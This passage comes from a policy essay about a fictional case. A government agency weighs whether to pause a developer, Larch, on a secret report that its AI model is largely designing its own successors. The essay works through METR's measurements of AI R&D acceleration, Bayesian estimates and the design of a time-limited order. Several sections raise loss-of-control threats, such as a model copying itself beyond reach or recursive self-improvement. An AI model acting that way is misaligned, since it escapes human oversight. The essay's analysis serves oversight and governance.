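Analysts can also mistake one source for several. Suppose the engineer confided in a friend by email, foreign spies stole the email, and an American agency intercepted the spies' report on it. If the engineer also talks to the agency, the file will contain both an insider's account and an intercept, but both come from the engineer. Deception is a particular worry here because a foreign government that wanted to delay America's leading developer could plant a false message on a line it knew the Americans were tapping.

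### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts make two judgments about a claim like the one against Larch. Likelihood is how probable they think the claim is, and confidence is how good a basis they have for that estimate. According to ODNI, confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give even odds that Larch's model runs its own research, but with low confidence, because one good report could move the estimate to 10 or 90 per cent.

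The standards date from 2007, and the director last approved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's directive *IC Analytic Standards*. But researchers at the National Intelligence University found that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies use high, moderate and low, but they disagree about the criteria. "Moderate confidence" may therefore mean different things at different agencies, and it doesn't give an official the probability needed to decide about Larch.

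Under a more useful part of the directive, analysts should, where appropriate, name the indicators that would make them more or less certain. For Larch, an obvious indicator is the record of who designed and approved its last five training runs, which the company could produce in an hour if asked.

### What outsiders can already measure

Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks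 were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

These measurements get harder as the models improve, partly because someone has to find out how long the tasks take people. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It had also shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly by changing the mix of tasks.

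The trend is more robust than the individual estimates of time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

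The tests also measure coding better than judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to check, so even a very high coding score would not prove the main allegation against Larch.

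The best public evidence about a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. When they included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

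Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a simpler story of one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

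Companies' summaries can mislead in the same way as the government's public version of the Iraq estimate. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

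This evidence makes it more believable that Larch's research is speeding up. It doesn't show that Larch's model has largely taken over from its engineers, which is a much stronger claim than a doubling of research speed. If METR's staff could only narrow the range to 1.3 to 3 after eleven weeks inside a cooperative company, an agency with a few intercepts should be cautious about its own estimate.

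### The probability that the report is true

Suppose that, before any secret report arrives, there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer in Larch's position has a model that is rapidly improving its own successors. If it has one, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agency will receive a report like this. If it doesn't, the chance is still 10 per cent, because sources sometimes exaggerate and data centres can run at full load for ordinary reasons.

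Out of 1,000 such developers, 50 would have the model and 950 would not. The agency would receive 40 true reports (80 per cent of 50) and 95 false ones (10 per cent of 950). The chance that any one report is true is therefore

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent.

The figure is this low because many more developers lack a dangerous model than have one. Many people would guess nearer 80 per cent because the agency detects most of the dangerous models.

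Now suppose that the agency tells each developer the substance of the report and listens to the answer. A developer whose data centre was busy with customers can show its billing records. If these rebuttals cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 4 per cent and never clear a developer that really has the model, 38 false reports survive alongside all 40 true ones. The chance that a surviving report is true is

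40 / (40 + 38) ≈ 51 per cent.

This benefits the agency as well as the developers. The agency drops 57 mistaken cases and has a stronger case against any company that couldn't answer.

### When that is enough to act

Let *C* be the cost of stopping a developer whose model is not dangerous, and *L* the loss that an order prevents when the report is true, after subtracting the order's own costs. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, an order prevents *pL* on average and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth making when

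*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For a two-week pause, *L* might be nine times *C*. Larch would lose some revenue and part of its lead, but the pause might prevent an irreversible step. The threshold is then 10 per cent, and the untested report, at 30 per cent, is well above it.

A lasting ban does far more harm if it is wrong, because it could destroy the company. It also prevents less than it seems to, since rivals would continue similar research. If *L* only equals *C*, the threshold is 50 per cent. The untested report falls well short of that. A report that survived Larch's rebuttal would exceed the threshold by one percentage point, far too small a margin when the inputs are this rough.

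The agency can use the same figures to decide whether to hear Larch before pausing its research. If it acts on all 135 reports at once, it prevents losses of 360*C* (40 times 9*C*) and wastes 95*C*, for a net gain of 265*C*. If it hears the developers first, it wastes only 38*C* and gains 322*C*, but some of the real dangers might get out of control during the delay. Hearing first remains better unless that would happen in more than about 16 per cent of the real cases. If the agency fears a higher share, it can impose the pause and hear Larch while the pause is running.

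### How much depends on the invented numbers

The starting probability makes an enormous difference.

| Chance before any report | After an untested report | After a failed rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 30% | 51% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% |

An official who starts at 1 per cent shouldn't order even the two-week pause without hearing Larch, while one who starts at 20 per cent has enough evidence to justify the ban. The two may agree completely about the secret file and disagree about the pace of AI progress, which they could debate openly because most of the evidence on it is public.

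The false-alarm rate is mostly a guess, because no agency has published a record of how such reports turned out. If the rate is 30 per cent instead of 10, the chance that an untested report is true falls to 12 per cent. The rate would probably also rise after the first order, once Larch's competitors and foreign governments realised that they could stop a developer by spreading an alarming story.

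A second report with the same error rates would raise the probability to 77 per cent if it were independent, but would leave it at 30 per cent if it came from the same engineer by another route. Officials therefore need to know how many original witnesses there are, not just how many documents.

Rebuttals can also clear a guilty developer. Larch's managers might lie, or might not know what their own model is doing. Suppose developers persuade the agency to reject 10 of the 40 true reports. Then 44 per cent of the remaining reports are true, and 15 per cent of the "cleared" developers have the dangerous model. That 15 per cent risk is still above the threshold for a short pause, so the agency shouldn't lift a pause on a company's word alone.

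Rapid improvement isn't always dangerous either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If only a third of true reports would lead to a harm that an order against Larch could prevent, the chance that the order does any good falls from 30 to 10 per cent, which makes even the pause borderline.

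Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake might set *L* at 999 times *C*. The threshold then drops to 0.1 per cent, and almost any rumour would justify an order. But stopping Larch could also be catastrophic if it let a more reckless developer take the lead, and there will be rumours about that too. When the stakes are very large on both sides, an official can't use their size to decide which way to lean.

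### The argument for acting at once

If Larch does produce a new version every few weeks, it would produce a dozen or more during a year-long court case. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without much human help, less than a year away. An agency that waited for a judge to settle the facts could easily be ruling on a model Larch had already replaced.

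The harms are also unequal. A government can compensate Larch for two lost weeks, but it can't retrieve a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them, and it may be unable to regain control of a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

Disclosing the evidence could also expose sources. If Larch identified the engineer, the agency would lose its warning about the next version. If even a summary of the evidence could get an informant killed, officials would have to choose between issuing an order without explaining it and not issuing one.

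### The argument for waiting

Larch's records contain the facts that would settle the matter. METR gained access to Anthropic by agreement, so the agency could at least ask to inspect Larch's training logs the same day. Secret intelligence is a good reason to make that request, but it is a poor substitute for inspecting the logs. The agency would have to rely on that intelligence only if Larch refused or there was a credible fear that it would destroy the logs.

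Claims of urgency also deserve some suspicion. *Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* (2026) points out that whether a threat is imminent often depends on data and assessments that the executive branch itself produces. The people who say there is no time for a hearing may therefore be the only ones who can check whether that is true. Emergencies usually leave some time. The American government, for example, took several weeks to begin military operations after the September 11 attacks.

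And a pause isn't always reversible. Engineers leave, customers sign with competitors, and investors may not lend to a company that the government has called dangerous without explaining why.

These objections rule out a ban based on the untested report, but not a short pause. Given the invented figures, it is reasonable to pause new training runs for two weeks, provided that someone uses the time to find out whether the report is true.

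### Amodei's proposal and the role of Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a broadly similar power on June 10, 2026, two days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter took his company's models offline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would first have to test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

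According to Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

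Amodei's proposal only partly fits the Larch case. If "deployment" means release to customers, the government could block a release, but Larch could keep using the model in its own laboratory, where the alleged danger is. But the proposal would base decisions on outside testing. Under such a law, a secret report could prompt officials to test Larch's model quickly, and they would then use the results to justify a lasting order.

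Some critics of the June letter want Congress to write the rules before officials stop anyone else. Rozenshtein argued that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to establish "meaningful standards and a defined process". Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, measured the letter against several principles: companies should know the rules in advance, and officials should act only where they have clear authority and treat like cases alike. On the day of the letter, Anthropic had also called for a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

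Amodei and these critics agree on a good deal. It is harder to say what officials should do if the alarming report arrives before Congress passes the law. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may be transformed in that time. A technical standard could also be out of date by the time it passed, given METR's trouble in measuring the newest models. Congress could avoid some of these problems by settling the procedure now, including who tests a model and how long a pause can last, and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency that publishes them.

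### Five ways an order can lose legitimacy

Even a correct order against Larch could look arbitrary to the people it binds. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, a 2020 law review article, Deeks asks how much it helps if officials have to give reasons that the public can't see. Deeks thinks public reasons are almost always better, so the article compares secret reasons with no reasons at all. Officials who must explain their reasons to colleagues in writing have to gather the arguments and answer objections. Their subordinates may notice if they decide the next case differently. The public may also trust a decision more if it knows that officials went through this process.

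Deeks admits that this is a weak constraint. Colleagues may think alike or feel unable to object. For several years, for example, officials relied on secret legal memos approving harsh interrogations. Assurances that officials debated a decision thoroughly can also falsely reassure the public, because no outsider can check them.

In Larch's case, the most direct harm is that the order may rest on an error nobody has tested. In the invented figures, 95 of the 135 reports are false. Larch's employees and customers may not know those odds, but they will know that the company had no chance to respond. They therefore have no reason to accept the order as fair, whether or not Larch has the dangerous model.

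Even if the evidence were excellent, the order could still be a pretext. A president who dislikes Larch's chief executive could sign the same unexplained order as one who fears the company's model. Many people suspected a vendetta behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and because the government stayed silent, they had no way to find out whether they were right.

Secret intelligence also makes unequal treatment more likely, even when officials are honest, because agencies learn about the developers where they happen to have sources. Larch might have to stop because one unhappy engineer talked to an agency, while a competitor with a faster model and a loyal staff carries on. Frazier's principle that like cases deserve like treatment is hard to follow when officials know much more about one company than about the others.

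Developers may become less candid, as they might about weaknesses in encryption. A company that expected a study like METR's to end in a stop order could refuse to take part in the next one, or redact the alarming parts more heavily. If engineers stopped writing down their worries, the company's own managers would also know less.

Finally, foreigners would have to interpret an unexplained order. Allied governments and businesses that depend on Larch would learn that Washington can cut off their research partner or supplier overnight. China might suspect that the US government had stopped Larch publicly to continue the work in secret. If its leaders believed that, they would have a reason to speed up their own research, and the order would have worsened the original danger.

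Some of these drawbacks depend on which part of the decision is secret. *Secret Law* (2018) weighs the practical security uses of unpublished law against its threat to democratic accountability, individual liberty and the separation of powers, and argues that some secret rules are much more objectionable than others. A secret rule about when a developer must stop would be among the worst, because no developer could follow it. Withholding the name of an informant inside Larch is less objectionable, and officials could do so while publishing the rule.

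### An order that would lower these costs

A more defensible order would bar Larch, for 14 days, only from releasing the model, copying its weights to another site, or using it to design or train a successor. Larch could go on selling its existing products. The order would expire automatically unless a judge, after reading the first test results, approved a single extension to 30 days in total. After that, the agency would have to justify a new order with evidence that Larch could answer. The short term limits the damage if the agency is mistaken or acting on a pretext. However, a real danger might take longer than 30 days to confirm, and Larch could refuse to cooperate until the order expired.

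Larch would receive an unclassified summary along with the order. It might read:

> Since September, an unreleased model may have planned most of Larch's research on the model's successor, with little human direction. We consider this less likely than not, but too dangerous to ignore. Our information comes from one original source and from indirect signs of computing use. One agency disagrees with our assessment.

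Officials would hate to sign the second sentence, although it is the only honest wording at 30 per cent. The summary gives Larch something definite to rebut, and it keeps the kind of doubts that officials cut from the public version of the Iraq estimate. Its main drawback is the risk to the source. If only four people knew about the September research, officials would have to leave out the month, and perhaps the number of sources. Drafting also takes time. Deeks describes how government lawyers from different agencies sometimes agree that an action is lawful but disagree about why, and settle for the simplest statement they can all accept. A summary written that way could be too vague for Larch to answer.

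Cleared outside testers would do most to improve the evidence. They would read the secret file, inspect Larch's training logs and question its engineers, mixing important questions with routine ones. They could go back and forth between the file and the company, which British special advocates generally can't do. If their work cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent without missing any real cases, the chance that a report that passed their checks is true would rise to 81 per cent, enough to support a much longer restriction.

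Few people have the skills for this, and many of them work or have worked for Larch's competitors. The agency would need to agree on a list of testers with the industry, clear them in advance, and pay them to be available. Larch would also have to show its most valuable secrets to people it might not trust. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so testers with 14 days could not measure how fast Larch's research was moving, though they could probably find out who designed its last five training runs.

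The agency would send the whole file, including the dissent, to the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours. In an essay on classified briefings, Deeks argues that giving Congress secret reasons can make security decisions better and more legitimate. Members of both parties could ask why the agency had chosen Larch, which makes a personal vendetta harder to hide. But each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Members who hear only the agency's side may endorse a mistake, so they should receive Larch's written reply in the same folder.

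None of this deals with Larch's rivals. The agency could ask every developer above a published size the same questions about training runs, perhaps using Anthropic's computing threshold. That would partly correct for the fact that the agency happened to have a source at Larch. It would also reveal the agency's concerns to the whole industry and somewhat inconvenience companies that nobody suspects.

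The order would also require the government, one year later, to publish the summary, Larch's reply, the testers' findings and the probability that officials had assigned to the report. A judge could let the government withhold passages that would still expose a source. Officials would have a reason to be careful from the start because they would know that publication was coming, and foreign governments could later compare what Washington did with what it knew.

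The disclosure date also has drawbacks. It could expose informants who stay in place for many years, and allies may share less if their material is subject to a deadline. Analysts who expect their estimates to be published may make them blander. But publication is the only one of these safeguards that would help with the next case. After a dozen orders, officials and developers would have an actual count of false alarms to use in place of the invented 10 per cent.
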